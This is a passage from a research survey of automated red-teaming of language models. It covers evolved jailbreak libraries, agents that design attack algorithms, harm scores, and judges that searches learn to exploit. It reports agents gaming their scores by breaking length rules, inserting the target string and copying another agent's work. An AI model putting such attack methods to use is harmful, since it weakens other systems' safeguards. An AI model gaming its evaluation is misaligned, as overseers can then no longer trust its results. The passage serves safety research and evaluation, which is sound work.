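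The developers also tested how much the named operations contribute. Two of h4rm3l's operations are generic, and one of them can run any Python function on the text, so these two can express everything the others do. When the examples used only these two, the attacks the search found were significantly less successful. The set of possible attacks hadn't changed, so the named operations must have helped by making good attacks easier to find.

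In total, the search produced 15,891 new programs, of which 2,656 had an estimated success rate of at least 40%. These estimates are rough because each is based on only five requests. A program with a true success rate of 20% will succeed on at least two out of five requests about a quarter of the time, so some of the 2,656 were probably lucky. The attacks that worked best on one model were rarely as effective on the others, and all six models date from 2024 or earlier.

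### Programs that search

A h4rm3l program transforms a request in a fixed way. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues went further in *Claudini* (2026) by automating the design of attack algorithms like GCG. They gave a coding agent, a language model that can write and run code, a library of 33 published algorithms and their results. The agent reads the results, writes a new algorithm, runs it on a fixed computing budget, and uses the outcome to decide what to try next. The agent searches only for algorithms, which in turn use the target's gradients to search for attack text.

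Their main experiment gives an algorithm a harmless goal, which is to find 15 tokens that make a model output a particular random string of ten tokens. The harm score is the same token-forcing loss that GCG minimises, with the sign reversed. A random string has no meaning for an algorithm to exploit, so the loss mostly measures how well the algorithm searches. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to produce the string.

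The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, ran 100 experiments. For comparison, the researchers tuned the settings of 25 of the published algorithms with Optuna, a standard optimisation program, and gave each 100 trials. The agent's sixth algorithm had a lower loss than the best of these tuned algorithms, and its 82nd had a loss about ten times lower.

To measure the effect of the library, Panfilov and colleagues repeated the process with GCG as the only starting algorithm. The table gives the lowest training loss each agent reached.

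| Agent | Started from GCG only | Started from all 33 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

Some of this gap comes from a head start, because the agents with the full library began from its strongest algorithm, which had a loss of 3.78 before any tuning. GPT-5.5 never matched that loss when it started from GCG. Opus did, but its loss of 2.12 was still worse than the 1.70 that Optuna reached just by tuning the same published algorithm. The head start doesn't explain the whole gap, since both agents with the full library also improved a lot on their starting point.

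The comparison may understate the value of prior knowledge, because the agents that started from GCG still had internet access, and Opus used it to find another published method. At one point, GPT-5.5 looked at the solutions of a Claude agent running on the same machines and started building on them, so the researchers stopped that run and restarted it from an earlier point. Each combination of agent and library was apparently run only once, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

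### Training loss and test loss

The losses in that table are training losses, measured on the few random strings that the agent used to develop its algorithms, and an algorithm can do worse on new strings. Opus's best algorithm had a loss of 0.12 in training and 0.26 on new strings, and GPT-5.5's had 1.06 and 2.10. Both losses on new strings are still far below the training losses of the agents that started from GCG, so the conclusion about the library probably holds. An agent based on Kimi K2.6 did slightly better on new strings (0.24) than in training (0.28).

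In another experiment, which targeted an open safety classifier, the gap was much larger for published algorithms. Each algorithm worked on a single harmful query, and the researchers then measured its performance on 40 others. The first three rows are published algorithms, and the last two come from separate runs of the agent.

| Algorithm | Success rate on new queries | Loss on new queries | Training loss |
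|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 48% | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| MAC | 40% | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| TAO | 30% | 1.23 | 0.01 |
| Agent, run 1 | 75% | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Agent, run 2 | 80% | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Of the five algorithms, TAO had the lowest training loss but also the lowest success rate.

Test queries also reveal when an agent is gaming its score. Late in run 1, the agent ran out of real improvements and began using longer suffixes than the rules allowed and trying many random starting points. The training loss fell sharply, but the results on new queries did not improve. In the experiment with random strings, the ten-token target fit within the 15 tokens, so GPT-5.5 included it in its starting text. This was allowed and produced a very low loss, but it taught the researchers nothing about search, so they left it out of the main comparison.

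The algorithms developed on random strings also worked on a more realistic but still harmless task, making a model print "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. The model was a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, which is trained to resist prompt injection. The best agent-designed algorithms succeeded on all 50 instructions, while the best tuned version of a published algorithm succeeded on 82%. These algorithms need the target model's gradients, so outsiders can't run them on a commercial model.

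### Recombination more than invention

Most of the agents' progress came from combining published techniques and adjusting settings. Opus's best algorithm descends from a merger of two of its earlier versions, both based on the same published method. Opus then produced 46 variants of the merged algorithm that differed only in their settings, and the best was version 82. Its few new ideas were mostly ways to free a stuck search, such as randomly replacing some tokens. Panfilov and colleagues suspect their setup encouraged this pattern, because the agent had to run a complete attack to test any idea.

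*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies* similarly found that evolution with a language model mostly refines what it starts with. But recombining old attacks was enough to beat all 33 of them, so the lack of new ideas shouldn't reassure defenders much.

### Whole red-teaming systems

Other researchers have applied the same idea to attacks that need only a model's responses. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write complete red-teaming systems, which are programs that coordinate several calls to language models. In every generation, GPT-5 writes several systems. The one with the highest success rate on a small set of requests joins an archive that GPT-5 uses when writing the next generation.

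The archive started with two human-designed systems. The stronger one succeeded on 50% of requests to Llama 2 7B, and within six generations the search found a system that succeeded on 96%. When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger system from the archive and reran the search, it stopped improving after the second generation. This is further evidence that a good starting point matters, although it appears to rest on a single rerun. The search also did worse when they replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1, so a good archive was not enough by itself.

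Yuan and colleagues say that the best system contained emergent strategies, not just recombined parts of the archive. But they trace much of the system to published research that GPT-5 probably learned about in training. In one set of ten generations, all ten used attack templates and genetic operators, and eight used another well-known technique. The best system ran its own small evolutionary search, with crossover and mutation.

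Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, compared three versions of their search that differed in what the agent could change. All three began with the same nine attack techniques and ran for 30 cycles against GPT-4.1. In the first, the agent could only adjust numbers, such as how often to use each technique. In the second, it could also add techniques written as text templates. In the third, it could freely rewrite the program.

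| What the agent could change | Average success rate, cycles 18–30 | Best single cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 46% | 55% |
| Numbers and text templates | 64% | 83% |
| Any part of the program | 79% | 85% |

The freedom to write code clearly helped on average, but the best cycles of the last two versions had almost equal success rates. Code may therefore have made success more consistent without raising the highest rate much. The experiment covered one target and apparently one run per version.

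Gautam and colleagues also ran the unrestricted search against two other sets of models. Against four moderately resistant models, three of the nine starting techniques produced 90% of the successful attacks. Against two models that were more resistant, the starting techniques succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time, and two techniques from outside the original nine eventually produced 97% of the successes. Those two techniques resemble attacks that other researchers had published, and the agent's standing instructions included a list of techniques and hints. So the starting techniques weren't enough against the more resistant models, but the agent still relied heavily on existing knowledge. The two runs cost $116 in total for model queries.

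### RedDarwin's larger library

*RedDarwin* (October 2026) starts from a much larger library, with executable versions of 47 published jailbreak methods. An agent revises single methods, combines pairs and writes new ones. It chooses pairs using the same offspring rule as h4rm3l, so a mediocre method can still be chosen often if its descendants do well.

Revision improved 44 of the 47 methods and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. These rates come from the same 50 requests and four target models that guided the revisions, so they resemble Claudini's training losses. RedDarwin's developers also ran a fairer test on 50 new requests, with the same four models and three others. They used the earlier scores to choose the five best original methods and 11 of the best evolved ones. The averages below are calculated from the published results for each method.

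| Target | Five original methods | Eleven evolved methods |
|---|---|---|
| Four models used in evolution | 39% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 27% | 61% |
| MiniMax M3 | 40% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46% | 45% |

Evolution helped substantially and lastingly on two of the three new models but not on Gemini 3.8 Flash. One evolved method fell from 96.5% during development to 12% on Gemini, while another rose from 78% to 84%. Scores on the development models therefore predicted poorly which method would work best on Gemini, so it makes sense to keep many methods.

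In another test, agents could make up to ten queries per request to attack Gemini and adapt the methods as they went. An agent based on Kimi K3 succeeded on 25% of requests without a library, 50% with the original methods and 75% with the evolved ones added. An agent based on Grok 4.6 went from 30% without a library to 50% with all the methods. The test had only 20 requests, so 25% is five successes. Still, the results suggest that the evolved methods are useful on Gemini if an agent can adapt them, even though they had no average advantage when used unchanged.

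Similar projects use smaller libraries or narrower goals. In *JailbreakSkill*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) start with 16 methods and evolve new ones for the requests on which those fail. They report that evolution raised average success by 17.5 percentage points on one set of harmful requests and 13.4 on another. Because a request counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, some of that gain may come from the extra attempts. Yuan and colleagues say that EvoSynth evolves a separate attack program for each request and targets multi-turn conversations.

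### The case against seeds

Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoRed* that red-teaming is too narrow when it starts from seeds, which are lists of harmful requests that a search rewrites or adds text to. They say the results stay close in meaning to the original list, so the search misses whatever the list leaves out.

Diao and colleagues' own method begins with descriptions of fictional people, such as engineers and pharmacists. A language model with weak safety training writes a harmful request from each person's point of view. A second model scores each request from 0 to 6 by predicting how many of six small target models it would work on, and the first model rewrites the requests with low scores. Diao and colleagues kept the requests that scored 6 as a "hard" test set and those that scored 5 as a "medium" one.

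Variety here means how much prompts differ from each other in meaning, with higher scores indicating more variety. AutoRed's two sets scored 0.83 and 0.80, compared with 0.65 for GPTFuzzer, 0.50 for AutoDAN and 0.47 for GCG. The hard set succeeded on 82% of attempts against GPT-4o and 44% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, higher than any of the four automated methods in the comparison. All the models tested are now old.

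AutoRed's prompts do seem more varied, but some of the difference comes from the methods' different goals. AutoDAN and GCG are designed to get an answer to a fixed request, so their prompts tend to stay close to it. Other methods that use seeds can produce prompts that are far from them. GPTFuzzer scored 0.91 on Diao and colleagues' measure of the distance between prompts and their seeds, slightly higher than AutoRed's medium set.

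The success rates are harder to interpret. AutoRed's test sets contain only prompts that the scoring model predicted would work on at least five of the six small models, and the other methods' prompts did not go through this filter. AutoRed also chooses its own requests, and some may be less harmful than those on a standard list. When Diao and colleagues asked models whether the hard set's prompts were harmful, DeepSeek's model classified 8% of them as harmful and GPT-4o 70%. The researchers conclude that the harm is well hidden, but some of the prompts may be fairly harmless.

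AutoRed still uses seeds in a broader sense, because it starts from a set of descriptions of people, and these affect the results. Among the people whose prompts succeeded most often, 21% worked in healthcare, 19% in construction and 14% in manufacturing. A different set of people might have led to different failures. Diao and colleagues did not test their method without the descriptions, so how much these seeds contribute is unknown.

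### Weighing the two sides

The arguments for and against seeds mostly concern different kinds of seeds. Claudini, AgenticRed and RedDarwin use libraries of attack methods, whereas AutoRed objects to fixed lists of requests. A tester could get the benefits of both by combining AutoRed's varied requests with RedDarwin's library of methods.

The experiments on libraries gave consistent results. Removing good starting material made the search worse in Claudini and AgenticRed, and agents in RedDarwin did worse without a library. Compositional Evolutionary Probing found the same with a much simpler search. Each experiment is small, but they used different models, search methods and measures of success, so the effect is probably real.

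They mostly measure how well a search does, however, and reveal little about what it misses. A library could raise the success rate and still steer the search away from unfamiliar weaknesses. AgenticRed's repeated use of the same few techniques and AutoRISE's slow start against stronger models both suggest that this happens. But starting without a library wouldn't necessarily help, because a language model that writes attacks still draws on what it learned in training. AgenticRed's repetition seems to come largely from GPT-5's training.

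None of these experiments included a direct test, which would run the same search with and without a library, allow both runs the same number of queries, and apply the same filter to the results. The test would then count the weaknesses that only one run found, ideally using repairs to tell separate weaknesses apart, as in the KataGo example.

### Analysis or prior knowledge

Seeding a search with past attacks is closer to giving a fuzzer a folder of old crash files than to symbolic execution. Symbolic execution uses a constraint solver to analyse the program under attack, while a library of jailbreak methods only contains what worked on other models.

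The library is still symbolic in another sense, because it contains explicit programs that a search can take apart and recombine. Two of the experiments held prior knowledge roughly constant to test whether this structure helps. In h4rm3l, named operations led to better attacks than generic ones that could do the same things, although the names carry some knowledge about what has worked before. In AutoRISE, an agent that could rewrite the program did better on average than one that could only add text templates, even though both began with the same nine techniques.

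Claudini and AgenticRed each compared libraries with different contents, but every entry was code in both conditions. The drop in loss from 2.12 to 0.12 is therefore evidence that knowing about more attacks helps, but not that the attacks need to be written as programs. A researcher could test whether the format matters by giving one agent the 33 algorithms as code and another the same algorithms as written descriptions. If both agents did equally well, the benefit of seeding would come from prior knowledge alone.

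## What the search is told to maximise

A search finds inputs that raise its harm score, whether or not they cause harm. Testers can score inputs to a sorting program by counting comparisons, but for a language model someone has to decide which responses are harmful and assign a number to how harmful they are. A poorly chosen score can lead a search away from the failures it was meant to find, as happened with neuron coverage.

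### Four harm scores for language models

| Harm score | What it rewards | What it misses | Signal before the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a target string | A reply that contains the chosen words | Whatever follows those words, and harm worded differently | Yes, if the searcher can see token probabilities |
| Toxicity classifier | Offensive language | Dangerous information in polite language | Yes, but weak if every reply is polite |
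| Judge's graded score | Content the judge considers harmful | Harm that the judge's instructions leave out | Some, once the model stops refusing outright |
| Success at a forbidden action | One specified event | Near misses and all other actions | None, unless partial steps earn credit |

GCG and AutoDAN both maximise the probability that the model outputs a target string. This score can guide a search from the first query, but it fixes the wording of the failure in advance, and the model's most harmful reply could be worded quite differently.

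*From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* (2026) shows how the target string relates to actual harm. Let s be the text the attacker adds to a request x, p(y | x, s) the probability of response y, and H(y) its harmfulness. The expected harmfulness J(s) is the average of H over the model's responses. Its gradient satisfies

$$\nabla_s \log J(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\nabla_s \log p(y \mid x, s)\right], \quad \pi(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x, s)\,H(y)}{J(s)}.$$

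So the best small step towards more harm is to make harmful responses more likely, weighting each by its current probability times its harmfulness. For example, suppose the correct answer to a sum is 25 and harm is the size of the error. The model answers 26 with probability 0.02, 35 with probability 0.01 and 42 with probability 0.001, and is otherwise right. These errors contribute 0.02, 0.1 and 0.017 to the expected error, so 35 gets 73% of the weight and 42 only 12%. A search whose fixed target is "The answer is 42" would ignore the error that contributes most. The weights also change as s changes, so a target that is sensible at the start may not remain so.

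ToxSearch and EvoTox use toxicity classifiers, which need only the text of the reply. These classifiers suit a search for insults or threats, but they are a poor guide to dangerous information, which a model can provide without rude language. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared several automatic scores with human ratings of the same responses. On responses that people considered at least partly harmful, the verdicts of OpenAI's moderation tool differed from the human ratings by 0.76 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the tool must have missed most of them.

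A judge model can read the request and the reply together and grade how much the reply would help. StrongREJECT, the scoring method that Souly and colleagues developed, uses the formula

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the judge's two ratings are rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. A reply rated 4 for specific and 2 for convincing scores (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5. Every refusal scores 0, however close the model came to answering, so against a model that always refuses, the search gets no more guidance from this score than from pass or fail.

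*Red-TTT* (2026) scores each attack by the probability a classifier assigns to "yes", which gives a finer signal than the classifier's yes-or-no answer. A pass-or-fail search would treat two failed attacks with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.30 the same, but this search can build on the one that scored 0.30.

For models that use tools, a search can score whether the model took a forbidden action, such as deleting a calendar entry it was told to keep. A program can check this without a judge, but every attempt scores 0 until one works. A tester could instead award 0.3 for opening the calendar, 0.6 for selecting the entry and 1 for deleting it, much as temporal-logic robustness gives credit for near misses in a simulator. The rewarded steps have to lead towards the failure. If the model opens the calendar in every ordinary conversation, giving credit for that step doesn't guide the search.

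### Severity, probability and breadth

"The worst input" can mean the one that causes the most severe failure, the one that causes failures most often, or the one that does the most total damage. Total damage also depends on breadth, which is how many situations the failure affects.

| Request | Loss per failure | Chance of failure | Requests a day | Expected loss a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert a large contract into another currency | £50,000 | 0.1% | 20 | £1,000 |
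| Round a total to the nearest pound | £1 | 90% | 1,000 | £900 |
| Add up an invoice with a duplicated line | £200 | 5% | 500 | £5,000 |

The contract has the most severe failure, rounding has the most probable one, and the invoice has the largest expected loss. If the calculation left out breadth, the contract would also have the largest expected loss, at £50 per request compared with £10 for the invoice. Ranking by attack success rate would put rounding first, because that measure counts a loss of £1 the same as a loss of £50,000.

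The severe failure is also the hardest to find. A search that ran the contract request 20 times would have a 98% chance of finding no failure.

Which request deserves attention first depends on who causes the failure. If customers trigger it by accident, expected daily loss is the sensible measure, and the company should fix the invoices first. But an attacker can repeat the contract request until it fails, with about a 63% chance of success within 1,000 attempts, so how often honest customers send it no longer matters. For a jailbreak, the useful measure of breadth is how many different forbidden requests one prompt works on.

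Published scales often merge these quantities. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades responses on four levels that combine severity with the likelihood of real-world harm. A response can reach the top level because its worst case is severe or because moderate harm is very likely, and the grade doesn't show which. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates likelihood and severity on separate seven-point scales. In both papers, likelihood means the chance that a given response leads to harm. The chance that the model gives that response is a separate quantity, which a search has to estimate by running the input repeatedly.

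Averaging can hide severe cases. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) warns that aggregate safety figures often obscure rare, high-impact failures, so it scores severity from 1 to 10.

### How a search exploits its judge

If a judge wrongly classifies 1% of harmless responses as harmful, a search that tries 10,000 inputs and gets only harmless responses will still record about 100 successes. An evolutionary search makes this worse by using those 100 inputs as parents to generate more like them. The judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the responses a search ends up with.

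In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), one automated attacker earned a high score through repetition, which gave no meaningful evidence about the defence under test. The paper calls this reward hacking and describes it as a key challenge for automated red-teaming.

Related problems appear outside red-teaming. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser meant to improve an agent's explanations. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the optimiser wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that answers with no content often won a positive score from models judging reasoning tasks. Neither work tested harm judges, but a harm judge is usually the same kind of model with different instructions.

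For jailbreaks, the best-documented error is counting any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies. They then collected 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks from four models, all now old, and had five people rate each response. The table compares some automatic scores with the median human rating. Bias is how much a score exceeded that rating on average, and the rank correlation shows how well the score ordered the jailbreaks by effectiveness against GPT-3.5.

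| Automatic score | Bias | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| Judge rating rule violations | +0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The moderation tool's average error looks acceptable only because so many of the responses were harmless. Checking for refusal phrases did worse than guessing because it tended to rank less effective jailbreaks above more effective ones.

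Souly and colleagues explain this with two further experiments on 37 jailbreaks. They used the jailbreaks to put forbidden requests to a model without safety training, which would have answered anyway, and harmless multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to make the answers worse. A search that maximises non-refusal is therefore likely to find inputs that get an answer but reduce its quality.

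StrongREJECT's advantage over the HarmBench classifier is small, and its developers chose the standard that the human raters applied. More importantly, a judge should measure how useful a reply is to an attacker. But better instructions have not made judges reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human audits to test recent judges on responses produced under attack and found them no better than a coin flip on average. It suggests that judge errors explain some of the reported gains of best-of-N attacks, which try many variations of a request and keep any that the judge accepts. This is plausible because more attempts may give the judge more chances to be wrong.

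### Where to set the bar for success

Researchers often convert a judge's graded score to pass or fail using a threshold, which affects the search as well as the reported result. In *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) evolved templates that condense a multi-turn attack into a single prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the templates, served as the target, and judged the replies on a scale similar to StrongREJECT's.

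Kim and colleagues first set the threshold at 0.25, but the three starting templates already passed it in 65% of valid trials. That left little room for improvement, so they raised the threshold to 0.70. The search then ran for five generations, produced two new families of templates, and succeeded in 103 of 230 trials (45%).

The paper concludes that the higher threshold made evolution possible. The threshold did keep the search going, but the new templates were no better than the starting ones on GPT-4.1. The new templates succeeded in 34 of 80 trials (43%), compared with 69 of 150 (46%) for the starting templates. In a separate test on five models, the best new family averaged 36.6% and the best starting template 36.0%. There were no successes on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's appendix also divides the 230 trials differently and gives a threshold of 3 out of 5, so the main figures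 are somewhat uncertain.

Longer replies scored higher, with a correlation of 0.34 overall and between 0.41 and 0.58 within each template. Kim and colleagues suspect that the judge favours elaborate replies. If so, a search could raise its score just by making the model's replies longer. But an accurate judge's scores would also show some correlation with length, because refusals tend to be short and detailed instructions long. Padding the replies with irrelevant text and having the judge score them again would test whether length alone raises the score.

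### What a mean score hides

In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) took three optimisers that developers use to improve prompts for everyday tasks and had them maximise a danger score instead, with no threshold. GPT-5.1 scored each reply from 0 to 1. The optimisers worked with 150 harmful requests and could change only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

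The table gives mean danger scores before optimisation and with SIMBA, which was the most effective optimiser on all four models.

| Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

These are large increases for tools not designed as attacks, and they show that testing a model on a fixed list of harmful requests can make it look much safer than it is. But the increases require control of the system prompt, which an ordinary chatbot user doesn't have. Shamsi and colleagues also don't say whether they measured the final scores on requests that the optimisers had not used.

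The mean scores give little information about severity. A mean of 0.35 could come from a model that gives detailed, dangerous instructions on 35% of requests, scoring 1 each time, and scores 0 on the rest. It could also come from a model whose replies all score 0.35, which the judge's instructions describe as borderline content with incomplete details. Shamsi and colleagues don't report how the scores were distributed.

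Maximising the mean score can also favour small increases across many replies over large increases in a few. With 150 requests, a system prompt that raises every reply's score from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the mean by 0.2, while one that raises 15 replies from 0.1 to 1 increases it by only 0.09. The search would choose the first prompt, even though only the second produces really dangerous replies. A tester who cares about severity could instead maximise the share of replies that score above 0.9. That share may be 0 for most candidates early on, so it might work better to search with the mean and then report both measures.

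### Objectives with several parts

If harmful answers are the only failures that count, a model that refuses everything looks perfect. *NAAMSE* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2026) therefore also tests models on harmless requests and counts a needless refusal as a failure.

NAAMSE scores the reply to a harmful request by adding a compliance score and a harm score. The compliance score ranges from 25 for a full refusal to 75 for full acceptance. The harm score ranges from −20 for a safe reply to 30 for a harmful one, and leaked personal data increases it by 10%. NAAMSE keeps the total between 0 and 100. For a harmless request, the scale is reversed, so a high score is always bad.

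| Request | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | full refusal | 5 |
| Harmful | full acceptance, safe content | 55 |
| Harmful | partial acceptance, low risk | 63 |
| Harmful | full acceptance, harmful content | 100 |
| Harmless | full refusal | 80 |
| Harmless | full help | 0 |

Pai and colleagues checked the score on two extreme agents, and it caught both. An agent that always refused averaged 4.5 on harmful requests and 79.9 on harmless ones, while one that always tried to comply averaged 69.1 on harmful requests and 7.7 on harmless ones.

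But combining everything into one number involves value judgements that are easy to overlook. NAAMSE treats a needless refusal as worse than a partial, low-risk answer to a harmful request, which many developers would dispute. A harmless reply can also score 55. When Pai and colleagues ran a version of the search that could only mutate prompts, the score stayed at about 53 in most rounds, probably because the model was complying fully without producing anything harmful.

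The alternative is to keep the goals separate. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures three goals besides the success rate. Coverage is the share of 14 categories of harm in which more than 10% of the generated prompts succeed. Diversity is the number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per category. Fidelity measures how closely the generated prompts resemble those of real users, by comparing how predictable the two sets are to a small language model trained on real prompts.

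In Jailbreak-Zero, which is not an evolutionary method, a language model writes thousands of prompts from a description of each category. Hu and colleagues then fine-tune that model on the prompts that worked. They can favour different goals by choosing different training examples. The target model was Llama 3.1 8B.

| Attack model | Coverage | Average success | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
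| Not fine-tuned | 64% | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Fine-tuned for success | 93% | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Success and diversity | 86% | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Success and fidelity | 86% | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Success, diversity and fidelity | 86% | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Fine-tuning for all the goals beat the original model on every measure. However, none of the four fine-tuned versions matches or beats another on every measure, so each is Pareto-optimal within this group. The best choice depends on the purpose, and Hu and colleagues suggest coverage for discovering risks, diversity for collecting training data, and fidelity for estimating how often a product will misbehave with real users. The diversity archives described earlier reflect a similar choice, since they keep a weak prompt if it fills an empty cell.

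None of these goals measures severity, because the judge only labels each response safe or unsafe. Hu and colleagues count a prompt as successful only if all five of the model's responses to it are unsafe. A prompt that draws an unsafe response 90% of the time passes this test 59% of the time, and one that does so half the time passes 3% of the time. The rule filters out prompts that succeed by chance, but it would also discard a rare and severe failure like the one with the currency contract.

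AlphaPetri uses a mixed objective to score whole scenarios. It builds on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which AI agents lead a model through realistic conversations and a judge rates its behaviour for qualities such as deception. AlphaPetri evolves the scenarios, which people normally write. A scenario scores well if it brings out misaligned behaviour, with a bonus if few earlier scenarios have triggered that behaviour and a penalty if it is a near-duplicate. The judge also has to distinguish deception the model chose from deception the scenario asked for, because a search can easily produce the latter by writing it into the instructions. AlphaPetri's developers have run only a small pilot, which can't show whether its scenarios are better than those people write.

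### Checking the winners

A second judge can catch inputs that merely fool the first. *TASO* (2025) guides its search with a judge that rates danger from 1 to 10, then evaluates the final prompts with a different classifier. If two judges each mistake 1% of harmless responses for harmful ones and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about roughly 1 in 10,000 harmless responses. But most judges are language models with similar training, so their errors are rarely independent and the real benefit is probably much smaller.

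Pai and colleagues' results show how much the choice of judge can matter. In their main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the target, wrote the mutations and judged the replies. They repeated the search with a Qwen model as the judge.

| Version of the search | Mean score, Gemini as judge | Mean score, Qwen as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79.8 | 61.8 |
| Exploring existing prompts only | 42.9 | 40.2 |
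| Mutation only | 54.8 | 19.8 |

The full system came first both times, but the other two versions swapped places. Each score comes from a single run of ten rounds, and the new judge also led the search to different prompts, so the drop isn't a reliable measure of Gemini's leniency. Having Qwen rescore the original replies would have been a better test.

Human review is slower but doesn't share the judge's weaknesses in the same way. It works best on the highest-scoring results, where the judge's mistakes accumulate during a search. Shamsi and colleagues read a random sample of 25 replies and agreed with the judge's scores. Even with no errors in 25, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 11%, and a random sample is weaker evidence about the highest-scoring results. Reviewers also need cases that weren't used to adjust the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge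 that developers adjusted until it matched human labels on 80% of a small set, but it matched only 52% on the full set.

Testing on held-out goals, which the search never sees, is the kind of check that revealed the gap between Claudini's training and test losses. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their attack model on nine categories of harm and tested it on the other five. Success rates rose two to four times on both groups, so the model had learned something that applied beyond its training categories. With more than 3,000 examples per category, though, results on the unseen categories got worse, which the training categories alone would not have shown. Held-out goals can't reveal a flaw in the judge, because a trick that fools it on one request may also fool it on the next. Results on held-out goals therefore need checking by a second judge or a human reader to be convincing.

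## Evolutionary search compared with gradients, trained attackers and people

Testers can search for inputs with high harm scores by evolving inputs, following gradients, training a model to write attacks, or asking people to write them. Published comparisons of these methods often conflict, mainly because few of them test every attacker under the same conditions.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

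A fair comparison gives all attackers the same access to the target, the same number of queries, similar computing power, the same goals and the same judge. This is difficult because the attackers work so differently. GCG can test 256,000 candidates in one run, which no person could match. But an equal limit on queries would favour a person, who can think between attempts without using queries, and a trained attacker, whose developers may have already used a huge number of queries in training that the limit doesn't count.

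Success rates also depend on what researchers count. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people tried prompt injections on AI agents. Participants made 271,588 distinct attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, a rate of 3.2%. But they could see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634, so the success rate per submission was 12.8%. All 13 models failed at least once, so the success rate per model was 100%.

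Many published comparisons, including those of RainbowPlus and AutoRed with their rivals, leave at least one of the five conditions unmatched. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that red-teaming has no standard way to measure success. Of the comparisons below, only Chen, Zhang and Tramèr's test in *Learning to Inject* (2026) comes close to meeting all five conditions.

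### Manual red-teaming

In 2022, red-teaming a language model mostly meant paying people to talk to it. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the US. In each attack, a worker talked to a randomly assigned model and tried to get it to say something harmful. The workers chose their own topics and briefly described their plan beforehand. At every turn, they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to find a failure and gave the researchers data for training safer models. After each conversation, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

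Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or about $1.50 to $1.90 per attack. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the results from a large crowd may mostly reflect a few people. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately let the workers decide what counted as harmful. The design has no fixed goals or common judge, which makes it good for discovering problems but poor for comparing attackers.

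OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the process in four steps. OpenAI first decides which risks to test and recruits people with relevant knowledge, such as scientists, security specialists or speakers of particular languages. It then chooses which version of the model they will test. Testing an early version without safeguards can reveal what the model is capable of, but not whether the planned safeguards have gaps. Next, it gives the testers instructions, an interface and a format for their reports. Finally, it compares their findings with its policies and turns the useful ones into automated tests for later models.

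People can find kinds of harm that nobody had listed, whereas most automated searches start from goals or categories someone has chosen. OpenAI found that automated attackers tend to repeat known tactics or produce new ones that don't work. But it expects human testing to get harder as models improve, because testers will need more expertise to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

### A genetic algorithm against 500 people

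The best direct comparison of evolutionary search with people comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025. The researchers attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using gradients, reinforcement learning, search and human attackers. For most defences, at least one attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the defences' developers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

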